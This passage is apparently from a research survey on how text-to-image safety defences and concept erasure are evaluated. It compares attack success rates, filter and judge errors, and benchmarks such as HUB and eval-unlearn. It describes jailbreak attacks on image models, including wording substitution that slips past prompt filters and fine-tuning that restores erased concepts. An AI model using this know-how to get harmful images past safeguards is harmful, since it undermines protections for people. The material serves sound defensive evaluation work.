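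The first difficulty was finding the pictures that contained children. The best of more than 20 automatic methods detected 93.9% of them, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions of pictures, missing 6% of those with children would leave millions of them in the collection.

Creţu and colleagues then trained models in the style of Stable Diffusion on two collections, with and without this filter, and asked people to judge the pictures. They measured safety by the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which

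$$1 - (1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

After filtering, at most 12 attempts were needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. Even a low ASR can offer limited protection when users can keep trying. At 5% per attempt, 59 independent attempts are enough to reach the same 95% chance.

Filtering made each attempt less likely to succeed, and the people in the successful images looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the added difficulty. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering of this kind gives limited protection to models accessed through a service and none to models with public weights.

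They also tested what perfect filtering would achieve, using a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion v1.4. No prompt they tried made the model draw the character, but fine-tuning on pictures of it did. The model had never seen the character, so it was learning something new rather than recovering hidden knowledge. Even completely removing a concept therefore cannot stop someone who has the weights and suitable pictures from teaching it to the model.

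Filtering out children also affected related subjects. On one of the two collections, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women and mothers looked less like photographs. A filter with fewer false alarms avoided some of these problems but caused others, including fewer recognisable playgrounds on the other collection.

The proxy leaves some uncertainty, since glasses may be easier or harder to combine with a child than the prohibited content. The models were also built on a much smaller scale than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues add that researchers don't know which images offenders would find useful, so they can't say how difficult producing them must be to deter offenders.

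## Why can published success rates not be compared directly?

Four papers measured how often the UnlearnDiffAtk attack brings back nudity after ESD has erased it, and they report 73%, 76%, 80% and 92%. All four name the same defence, concept and attack, so the differences must come from the details of each test.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of probability and both tests measure it accurately. The probability an ASR estimates depends on the prompts, the attack, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and how researchers combine several tries into one result. The paper is about language models, but the reasoning also applies to image models.

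### The prompts

Prompt sets differ in difficulty even when the model has no defence. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a detector flagged between 63% and 89% of the images generated by undefended Stable Diffusion v1.4, depending on which of four sets of nudity prompts the model received.

I2P's labels are also unreliable. Five people relabelled its prompts for Jin and colleagues and put 35.1% under copyright infringement, a category the original labels did not include, in addition to the 36.3% that turned out to be safe or irrelevant. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, and the share labelled harassment fell from 13.3% to 0.1%.

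These errors matter most when researchers use I2P to test prompt checkers, which have to recognise harmful requests. They matter less for tests of the generator, because a harmlessly worded prompt can still produce a prohibited picture. But many I2P prompts rarely produce one, and including them lowers every defence's failure rate.

Some researchers therefore keep only the prompts that make the undefended model produce prohibited content. *To Generate or Not?* (2023), which introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, used 142 such prompts for nudity from I2P. On such a set, a 10% ASR means the defence blocked about 90% of what the original model would have produced. On the full I2P set, where Schramowski and colleagues found 39% of the undefended model's pictures inappropriate, the same 10% would be a reduction of about three quarters.

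Using the same classifier to select prompts and judge the resulting images can also bias a test. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) chose 150 I2P prompts with a Q16 score of at least 95% for its violence test, then used Q16 to judge the defended model. If Q16 repeatedly flags harmless images from a prompt, that prompt is likely to be selected and count against every defence.

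### The attack, the access and the number of tries

*VisualErase* tested AdvUnlearn's erasure of Van Gogh's style with seven attacks. Four never succeeded, while the other three succeeded 2%, 44% and 68% of the time. The average is 16%, but an attacker who can choose among all seven would use TINA+, which succeeded 68% of the time. TINA+ requires access to the model's internals.

A low success rate may also mean that the attack was weak. Two of the four attacks that failed against AdvUnlearn produced the style only 40% of the time on the undefended model. Even attacks with the same name vary in strength. Three papers report ASRs of 28%, 44% and 83% for CCE against AdvUnlearn on Van Gogh's style. On the undefended model, CCE succeeded 86% of the time in the paper that reports 83%, and 60% of the time in *VisualErase*, which reports 44%.

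An ASR can also include failures that needed no attack. In *To Generate or Not?*, the model edited with UCE produced Van Gogh's style for 62% of ordinary prompts and 94% of attacked ones. The figures for ESD were 2% and 32%. The attack added about 30 percentage points for both, but it succeeded on 84% of the prompts that UCE had blocked and only 31% of those that ESD had blocked. ESD looks far better than UCE when measured by total ASR or by the share of blocked prompts that the attack got through, but no better when measured by the increase in percentage points.

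Giving an attack more tries can raise its success rate without improving the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison of two attacks on a language model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 tries per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second had one try. A method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries for 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of requests, whereas another paper had reported 31% for the same model and requests with a single reply.

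Tests of image models also differ in how many pictures they allow. Lu and colleagues kept the best of 24 pictures in their noise test, and the test of the IVO attack allowed 30 pictures per prompt. These success rates should not be ranked alongside rates based on a single picture.

The base model also affects the success rate. AEGIS had an ASR of 8% on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 27% on v2.1. But the effect isn't always large. When *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) erased guns from versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 10%, 2% and 4% of the time.

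### The definition of success

To decide whether a picture still shows Van Gogh's style, researchers often use a classifier that ranks 129 artistic styles. In *To Generate or Not?*, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD was 32% if Van Gogh had to rank first and 76% if he only had to be in the top three. The paper reports both because its authors thought the stricter rule missed some recognisable imitations. *VisualErase* requires first place, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* accepts any place in the top ten.

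Nudity tests vary just as much, although most use the same detector, NudeNet. It gives each body part it finds a confidence score, and researchers choose the minimum score and the parts that count. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts any exposed body part that scores above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses a minimum of 0.6 and includes feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only female breasts, genitals and the anus. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* sets the minimum at 0.8 because NudeNet gives many false alarms when the minimum is lower.

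These choices can change which defence looks better. In the FLUX.1 comparison by Fan and colleagues, MACE left fewer exposed body parts than ESD-u when every part was counted (256 against 312). When armpits, bellies and feet were excluded, ESD-u left slightly fewer (107 against 112).

No setting removes all of NudeNet's errors. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a manual check of 1,800 detections found both missed nudity and false alarms. *VisualErase* stopped using NudeNet as its judge because the detector often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures.

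### JailbreakDiffBench

Jin and colleagues built JailbreakDiffBench because, they write, prompt filtering, adversarial training and model-level moderation are difficult to evaluate without standardised frameworks. They tested prompt checkers and image checkers separately, then attacked complete systems.

The prompt test used 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 adversarial ones from the MMA-Diffusion attack. A simple word list caught 16% of the unsafe prompts. GPT-4o caught 91% but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. The most accurate checker was the smaller GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in its instructions. It caught 77% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. Adversarial prompts were often easier to detect than ordinary harmful requests. One small classifier caught 98% of MMA-Diffusion's original prompts but only 23% of the ordinary requests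 for illegal activities. A filter that does well on such attacks may therefore miss many plainly written requests.

For the image test, Jin and colleagues generated pictures with ten models and had people label them, which gave 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures. A perfect judge would have flagged only the harmful ones, which were 47.5% of the total. The last column gives the share that each judge flagged, calculated from the published error rates.

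| Judge | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged | All pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 3.99% | 0.30% | 2.1% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.38% | 0.12% | 10.2% |
| Q16 | 40.95% | 6.35% | 22.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.92% | 4.06% | 23.5% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.52% | 4.18% | 27.6% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.70% | 5.75% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.43% | 2.90% | 42.6% |

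So the same pictures could give a failure rate of 2% or 43%, depending on the judge. Some of GPT-4o's advantage probably comes from its instructions, because Jin and colleagues gave it nearly the same definitions of harm that the human annotators used. These included a broad category for pictures of political figures and other famous people, which a detector built for nudity or violence is not designed to flag. The results also combine all types of harm, so a judge that did badly overall may still be good at detecting nudity.

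The attack test used 400 prohibited requests and seven image models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.1 [dev]. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, the Multihead Detector checked the pictures, and GPT-4o classified the released pictures as harmful or harmless. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the seven models.

| Attack | Access | Passed both filters | Produced a harmful picture |
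|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Black-box | 54–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% |
| PGJ | Black-box | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6% |
| SneakyPrompt | Black-box | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | White-box | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | White-box | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% |

The attacks DACA and PGJ replace sensitive wording with milder language, which often gets past the filters but usually produces a harmless picture. Their success rate is over 50% if success means passing the filters, but less than 9% if it means producing a harmful picture.

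An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the rest of the system. Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced unsafe pictures 81% to 96% of the time in Meng and colleagues' test of an undefended model, but less than 1% of the time in Jin and colleagues' test. The prompts contain odd strings of text, which Jin and colleagues had told the prompt checker to refuse.

For the last three attacks, the two rates are identical on every model, which means GPT-4o judged every released picture harmful. The paper doesn't explain why. It also defines a successful attack as one whose picture matches the original prohibited request, but its formula for the ASR leaves that condition out. By a separate measure, often fewer than half of the pictures matched.

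People then checked the pictures that GPT-4o had labeled harmful, which lowered the attack success rates by at most half a percentage point. They did not look for harmful pictures that GPT-4o had missed, so this check could only lower the rates.

These results concern filters around unmodified generators. Jin and colleagues designed the benchmark to accept erased models too, but they report no tests of erased or adversarially trained models in the paper or its supplement, which lists unlearning among the defences they plan to add. JailbreakDiffBench therefore explains why attack success rates for such models are unreliable, but it does not provide better ones.

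### How judge error can reverse a ranking

The judges' error rates make it possible to calculate what a test will report. If a defence truly fails with probability α, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful pictures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless pictures that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation for language models, and it works the same way for pictures.

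Suppose defence A fails on 15% of test prompts and its developers use GPT-4o as the judge. They should expect to report a failure rate of 0.8643 × 0.15 + 0.0290 × 0.85 = 15.4%. If defence B fails on 20% and its developers use Q16, they should expect to report 0.4095 × 0.20 + 0.0635 × 0.80 = 13.3%. Defence B would have the lower published rate even though it fails more often.

With these error rates, Q16 would report 6.35% for a perfect defence and 40.95% for one that always failed. All real differences between defences are squeezed into that range. If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can undo the distortion by solving for α:

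$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

For defence B this gives (0.1327 − 0.0635) / (0.4095 − 0.0635) = 0.20, the true rate. But dividing by 0.346 makes any random error in the measured ASR almost three times as large, so the test must be much larger when the judge is poor.

Using the same judge for every defence helps but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's error rates can depend on the pictures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are still 60% for the first and 46% for the second, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second.

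Image defences seem especially prone to this problem because they replace prohibited content in different ways. Safe Latent Diffusion often puts a nude figure in a bikini, while another method might produce a landscape, and a nudity detector is more likely to flag the bikini by mistake. JailbreakDiffBench probably understates such false alarms, because its harmless pictures came from prompts chosen for their low harmfulness scores and included few borderline cases.

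A success rate can also be misleading when the same detector is used to train a defence and to test it, because the edited model might score well by producing nudity that the detector doesn't recognise. One method in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* uses NudeNet to guide its training, so the main tests use a different detector, Open-NSFW2. An appendix also reports NudeNet's results, with a warning that the training and test detectors are the same.

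### How much is chance?

AdvUnlearn's best-known result, a 21.13% attack success rate for nudity, probably comes from only 142 prompts. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* does not state the number of prompts, but it follows UnlearnDiffAtk's test procedure, which used 142 nudity prompts, and 30 out of 142 is 21.13%. Treating the prompts as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 29%.

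S-GRACE's lower ASR of 12.68% corresponds to 18 of 142 prompts, which is 12 fewer than AdvUnlearn, or 8.5 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from just below zero to about 17 points, so chance alone could just about explain it. If both methods were tested on the same 142 prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise, but that requires the individual results.

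Tests of styles and objects are often smaller. AdvUnlearn's 2% ASR for Van Gogh's style is one success in 50 prompts, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10%. Even zero successes in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Success rates also vary with the random noise from which generation starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* used 200 nudity prompts, first with one fixed starting noise for each prompt and then with 20 random ones.

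| Method | Failures in 200 pictures | Failures in 4,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 137 (68.5%) | 2,700 (67.5%) |
| UCE | 35 (17.5%) | 686 (17.2%) |
| ESD | 9 (4.5%) | 212 (5.3%) |
| Receler | 7 (3.5%) | 251 (6.3%) |

Receler did better than ESD in the small test but worse in the large one, while UCE had a much higher failure rate in both. Small tests can separate defences that differ greatly, but many papers claim an advantage of only a few points.

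### Why a fixed attack flatters a defence

The simplest way to test resistance to attack is to give every model the same fixed set of adversarial prompts. But those prompts exploit weaknesses in the models used to find them. An edited model may have different weaknesses, so the old prompts can fail even if new ones would be easy to find. Developers can also adjust a defence until it resists a published set, and the test then measures only how well it handles those particular prompts. AEIOU, for instance, did far worse against its developers' own targeted attack than in its ordinary test.

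An adaptive test searches for new inputs against each defence and accounts for how that defence works. UnlearnDiffAtk is partly adaptive because it searches separately against every edited model, but it uses the same general method each time and looks only for typed prompts. AdvUnlearn's higher ASR under learned embeddings shows how much a search limited to typed prompts can miss. A stronger test would start from the defence's design. For an edit confined to the text encoder, for example, it would look for inputs that reach the denoiser another way.

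*VisualErase* trains the model to turn noisy pictures of a concept into matching pictures without that concept, both with and without a prompt. None of the seven attacks it was tested against recovered Van Gogh's style, and the highest success rates were 8% for a celebrity and 0.1% for nudity. These are strong results, but all seven attacks existed before the defence, and none was designed to exploit the way it works.

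Researchers run few adaptive tests partly because they take so long. In *To Generate or Not?*, UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26 minutes per prompt on one graphics card for prompts involving nudity, violence or illegal activity. At that speed, testing 142 prompts takes about 62 hours for each defence. Testing a fixed set of prompts takes only as long as generating the pictures.

A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but a failed one does not show that a defence is secure, because a longer or different search might have succeeded. Apart from judge error and chance, an attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker with the same access could achieve.

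### What shared tests have done for language models

Research on language models has more shared tests than research on text-to-image models. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list three widely used sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench also supplies a trained classifier to judge the replies, and JailbreakBench specifies how to judge them. Researchers who follow these rules at least hold the requests and the judge constant.

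Alotaibi and Ahmed found three definitions of attack success in the papers they reviewed. Some researchers look for set phrases in the reply, some use a trained classifier, and others ask a language model to judge. One attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 90% of the time when measured by set phrases and 74% of the time when judged by a GPT model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that nobody had published an adaptive attack on any of the four diffusion-based defences they reviewed.

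Shared prompts can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that its creators had written to violate companies' usage policies. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered the harmless requests would look unsafe, much as a prompt checker that correctly allows I2P's mislabelled prompts appears to miss harmful ones.

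Any fixed test set also becomes outdated as developers train against it and attackers find new methods. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes renewable benchmarks for language models so that safety tests can keep up with new models and attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring before testing, check that the prompts fit that definition, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack. For image defences, this would mean having people label a sample of each edited model's pictures, including those the judge passed as safe.

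## What do shared benchmarks find?

Several research groups have tested many defences on the same base model, with the same prompts and judge. This removes most of the differences that make separately published success rates hard to compare, although a judge can still make more mistakes on one defence's images than on another's.

Early benchmarks were narrow. The Unlearned-DM leaderboard ranked edited models by how well they resisted one attack, UnlearnDiffAtk. UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 dataset of stylised pictures, covered only artistic styles and ordinary objects. Three later benchmarks cover more of the content that developers want to block.

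### Seven methods on 33 concepts

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024; presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025), compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Its 33 concepts are ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content: nudity, violence and disturbing images. It leaves out ordinary objects such as cars because Moon and colleagues considered them too general to be realistic targets for erasure.

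Each concept has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote 10,000 of them by listing attributes of the concept and combining up to three at a time into a scene. Another 5,000 are translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The last 1,000 are adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell.

The seven methods are SLD, ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia uses techniques from continual learning to preserve the model's ability to depict other subjects. Each method erased the celebrities, styles and characters one at a time, but had to suppress all three kinds of unsafe content together.

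The evaluation covers six aspects: removal of the concept, match between picture and prompt, effect on related concepts, translated prompts, adversarial prompts, and computing resources required. The table averages the results over the four categories.

| Method | Concept appears, ordinary prompts | Concept appears, translated prompts | Concept appears, adversarial prompts | Related concepts drawn correctly | Time to edit |
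|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.9% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 59.2% | – |
| SLD | 22.8% | 8.6% | 19.6% | 50.2% | none |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 19.8% | 28.0% | 52.8% | 37 minutes |
| ESD | 14.3% | 6.9% | 14.8% | 26.0% | 106 minutes |
| UCE | 25.0% | 11.6% | 25.2% | 53.5% | under 1 minute |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 8.0% | 16.6% | 13.1% | 500 hours |
| Receler | 8.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 31.6% | 100 minutes |
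| MACE | 14.8% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 140 minutes |

No method was best on every measure. Receler removed concepts most thoroughly with all three kinds of prompt. But when a prompt asked for an erased character along with other things, such as a lake and a pair of sunglasses, Receler's images included the fewest of those other things.

Moon and colleagues also ranked the methods on nine measures and averaged the ranks. UCE had the best average, 2.8, followed by Receler with 3.3. This average favours methods that change the model little, because only three of the nine measures concern erasure. The unedited model would have beaten every method on FID, visual quality and related concepts. UCE ranked sixth of seven on two of the three erasure measures.

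Results vary widely by category. UCE cut the share of pictures showing the target from 62.8% to 0.1% for celebrities and from 68.3% to 3.4% for characters, but only from 64.7% to 60.3% for unsafe content. Even with Receler, the best method for unsafe content, 27.2% of pictures still showed it.

Concept Ablation worked less well on prompts translated into other languages. After it was used to erase Tom Cruise, he appeared in 0.5% of images from English prompts but 37.5% of images from translated ones. Most other methods did no worse on translated prompts, partly because Stable Diffusion v1.5 produces less unsafe content from prompts in other languages even without these methods.

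The ranking also depended on the prompts. On I2P, SLD left the least unsafe content (16.0%, against 17.3% for Receler). The undefended model produced unsafe pictures nearly twice as often on HUB's own prompts as on I2P, and on HUB's prompts Receler did better than SLD (27.2% against 33.9%).

### What erasing Pikachu does to bananas

HUB separately tests related subjects. For each target, Moon and colleagues searched WordNet, a large database of English words, for the 100 words that had the highest CLIP scores with that target. They had each model draw ten pictures of each word and measured how often the right subject appeared.

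The words closest to a target in CLIP's vectors can be related to it by colour or shape as well as by meaning. For Pikachu, they include lemons and bananas as well as other cartoon characters. The table shows one related word for each of five targets.

| Erased concept | Requested | No defence | SLD | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | Selective Amnesia | Receler | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
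| Pikachu | Banana | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Mickey Mouse | Minnie Mouse | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | Manet | 100% | 70% | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 30% | 90% |
| Taylor Swift | Madonna | 90% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Unsafe content | Baby | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% | 10% |

Each figure is based on only ten pictures, so a gap of 10 or 20 points may be chance. The averages over all the words are more reliable, and they show large losses for the methods that erase most thoroughly. They also weaken Receler's reputation for leaving other pictures intact, which rests mainly on FID. After Receler erased unsafe content, FID on everyday captions rose only from 13.2 to 15.9, but the share of related words the model drew correctly fell from 61% to 33%.

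Stronger erasure does not always do this much damage to related concepts. When the erased concept was a character, UCE left it in 3.4% of pictures and drew 50% of related words correctly, while ESD left it in 4.7% and drew only 33% correctly. A quick edit to cross-attention, such as UCE, may therefore be the better choice for a narrow concept with a distinctive name.

### Adversarial prompts and unsafe content

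HUB's attack test uses the same Ring-A-Bell prompts for every method. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts using only the text encoder, so it doesn't account for how a defence has changed the denoiser. The prompts barely work as attacks for celebrities, styles and characters, because the undefended model generated the target less often from them than from ordinary prompts (44% against 63% for celebrities, for example).

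The test is harder for unsafe content. Across five runs with different random seeds, Moon and colleagues found unsafe content in an average of 80% of the original model's pictures, 78% with UCE, 50% with SLD, 48% with ESD, 37% with Receler and 36% with MACE. The table breaks down a single run, in which Receler's average was slightly higher, at 39%. It also shows how much each method worsens other pictures, using ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences. A higher score means that pictures suit their prompts better.

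| Method | Nudity | Disturbing images | Violence | Related concepts drawn correctly | ImageReward, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62% | 92% | 84% | 61% | 0.17 |
| SLD | 28% | 72% | 53% | 54% | 0.11 |
| Concept Ablation | 38% | 69% | 70% | 45% | 0.12 |
| ESD | 22% | 62% | 59% | 12% | −0.28 |
| UCE | 63% | 90% | 81% | 57% | 0.19 |
| Selective Amnesia | 31% | 60% | 43% | 10% | −0.78 |
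| Receler | 21% | 45% | 51% | 33% | −0.07 |
| MACE | 22% | 40% | 46% | 13% | −1.40 |

Receler is the only one of the seven that uses adversarial training, and MACE matched its resistance without it. But MACE damaged the model far more. Receler also beat ESD, which has the same training target, on both resistance and picture quality. This suggests that adversarial training can improve the balance between resistance and quality, even if it doesn't give the lowest failure rate.

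The evidence is indirect, because Receler also differs from ESD in using small added networks and a mask. Receler's advantage over ESD was about as large on ordinary prompts (27% against 34%) as on adversarial ones. If the adversarial search were the main reason for this advantage, the gap should have been wider on adversarial prompts. HUB did not test AdvUnlearn, so it cannot show whether training the text encoder adversarially works better.

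Receler's 21% for nudity is also far above the 1.1% that its developers reported for Ring-A-Bell. Moon and colleagues generated their own attack prompts, had one model suppress three kinds of content, and used Q16 as the judge. Any of these choices could explain part of the difference.

### The eval-unlearn leaderboard

Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) argue in *eval-unlearn* that earlier benchmarks, including HUB, are hard to extend because each is a fixed package of data and code. They instead provide a software library, called Eval-Learn in its documentation, that developers can extend with their own methods and tests. The library has twelve methods, including AdvUnlearn, and runs nearly all of them on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

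The library has nine measures. Four are attack success rates, one on I2P prompts and three under the attacks Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. Three measure quality: FID, the CLIP score and TIFA, which checks whether each part of a prompt appears in the picture. The other two, ERR and UA-IRA, measure how well the model keeps other concepts.

Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* ranks the twelve methods on erasing nudity. SAFREE, SAeUron, TraSCE and Concept Steerers steer generation, as SLD does. SSD and CoGFD change the weights.

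| Rank | Method | ASR, I2P | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score | Average BenchScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 157.90 | 25.48 | 0.808 |
| 2 | MACE | 4% | 0% | 8% | 133.17 | 26.35 | 0.804 |
| 3 | SLD | 2% | 0% | 0% | 133.37 | 25.80 | 0.772 |
| 4 | UCE | 6% | 10% | 8% | 129.66 | 27.16 | 0.759 |
| 5 | AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% | 25% | 126.15 | 25.83 | 0.746 |
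| 6 | SAFREE | 16% | 10% | 33% | 133.61 | 26.27 | 0.719 |
| 7 | SAeUron | 10% | 0% | 17% | 196.11 | 24.80 | 0.691 |
| 8 | CoGFD | 16% | 10% | 50% | 129.93 | 25.48 | 0.607 |
| 9 | ESD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 242.05 | 21.36 | 0.595 |
| 10 | Concept Ablation | 20% | 20% | 50% | 126.83 | 26.13 | 0.491 |
| 11 | TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 230.96 | 16.69 | 0.488 |
| 12 | Concept Steerers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 236.58 | 15.62 | 0.423 |

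The ranking depends on a composite score that combines safety, *S*, with quality, *Q*:

$$\mathrm{BenchScore}(\alpha) = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

The leaderboard calculates this once with α = 0.6 and once with α = 0.4, then sorts by the average, which gives safety and quality equal weight. ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers withstood every attack but finished in the bottom four because they damaged other pictures so much.

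The leaderboard doesn't show how *S* is calculated. Solving the two published scores for *S* gives 0.86 for ESD, 0.93 for TraSCE and 0.75 for Concept Steerers, although all three have attack success rates of zero. The safety score must therefore include something besides these rates.

AdvUnlearn's fifth place is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the ranked model may have been trained for far too few steps. Eval-Learn's *AdvUnlearn* page sets a default of 5 training steps and warns that published results typically use 100 to 1,000. AdvUnlearn's developers used 1,000, and the example settings on the same page use 100. The leaderboard does not state which setting produced the ranked model. If it was the default, AdvUnlearn's search for adversarial inputs had almost no time to affect the weights.

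The tests also appear to be very small. All the I2P rates are multiples of 2%, all the Ring-A-Bell rates are multiples of 10%, and all the MMA-Diffusion rates are close to multiples of one twelfth. Tests with about 50, 10 and 12 prompts respectively would produce this pattern. Eval-Learn's *ASR I2P* page, by contrast, allows up to 500 prompts by default.

If the MMA-Diffusion test used 12 prompts, AdvUnlearn failed on three of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%. UCE and MACE would have failed on one each, with an interval of about 1% to 35%. Zero failures on ten Ring-A-Bell prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%. These results cannot distinguish most of the methods in the upper half of the table from one another.

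The FID values also suggest small samples. They are all above 120, while HUB's are mostly between 13 and 17, and FID rises when it is computed from few images. The table has no row for the undefended model, so readers cannot tell how much of each value comes from the edit.

MMA-Diffusion is still a useful addition. According to Eval-Learn's *ASR MMA Diffusion* page, the attack uses white-box access to the tested method's text encoder to search for prompts. AdvUnlearn edits that encoder, so the search targets its defence directly. ESD and UCE leave the encoder unchanged, so their edits don't affect the search.

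A benchmark that runs every method through the same program can still test a poor version of some of them. On the leaderboard, ESD blocked every attack but had an FID of 242, while in HUB it still produced nudity on 22% of adversarial prompts and had an FID of 15.7. UCE gave no protection against Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts in HUB but let through only 10% on the leaderboard. The benchmarks use different settings, judges and sample sizes. The small samples could explain some of the disagreement, but not the very poor quality of ESD's images on the leaderboard.

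### Sexual, copyrighted and political content

HUB has no political content, and the leaderboard covers only nudity. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, bases its categories on the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies. Its six main categories, divided into 14 subcategories, are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity.

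The researchers started with 12,251 prompts from existing datasets, web images and GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts in clearer language, removed near-duplicates and checked the categories by hand. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts, each with a note on what makes its pictures objectionable.

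The judge is a small vision-language model that receives this note and checks whether the picture contains the element the note describes. It judged 91.8% of risky pictures correctly. Because it looks for a specific element, it can recognise copyright and political problems that general-purpose detectors miss, but it may overlook prohibited content that the note doesn't mention.

The measure, called the risk ratio, is the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures is risky. If a defence fails on 20% of single pictures and the two attempts are independent, its risk ratio is 36%.

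Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Negative prompting subtracts the prediction for unwanted content during generation. SPEED edits weights directly, as UCE does. SafetyDPO and TRCE fine-tune the model. The table gives the risk ratio for three categories and, in brackets, the FID after each defence.

| Defence | Sexual | Copyright | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 82.6% | 91.4% |
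| Negative prompting | 85.9% (15.82) | 56.7% (14.51) | 66.2% (14.44) |
| SLD | 87.4% (14.90) | 64.6% (13.14) | 64.4% (14.70) |
| SAFREE | 87.9% (17.58) | 54.5% (15.21) | 67.1% (15.45) |
| UCE | 61.8% (16.60) | 54.5% (50.17) | 23.9% (29.60) |
| RECE | 39.9% (23.05) | unusable | unusable |
| SPEED | 67.0% (21.81) | 85.4% (18.09) | 20.1% (11.17) |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% (15.82) | unusable | unusable |
| MACE | 19.0% (36.52) | 28.1% (41.94) | 0.5% (31.14) |
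| TRCE | 3.2% (12.11) | 15.7% (22.54) | 5.9% (11.10) |

The FIDs for sexual content come from models that also had to suppress violence, disturbing content and illegal activities. "Unusable" means training collapsed. The undefended rates exactly match those for explicit pornography, cartoon characters and political figures, so the three columns probably cover only these subcategories. Other subcategories, such as logos and political metaphors, may be harder or easier to suppress.

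TRCE had the best balance between safety and picture quality in all three columns. But in this test it failed on 40% of prompts for illegal activities, while MACE failed on 15%. Several people worked on both TRCE and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

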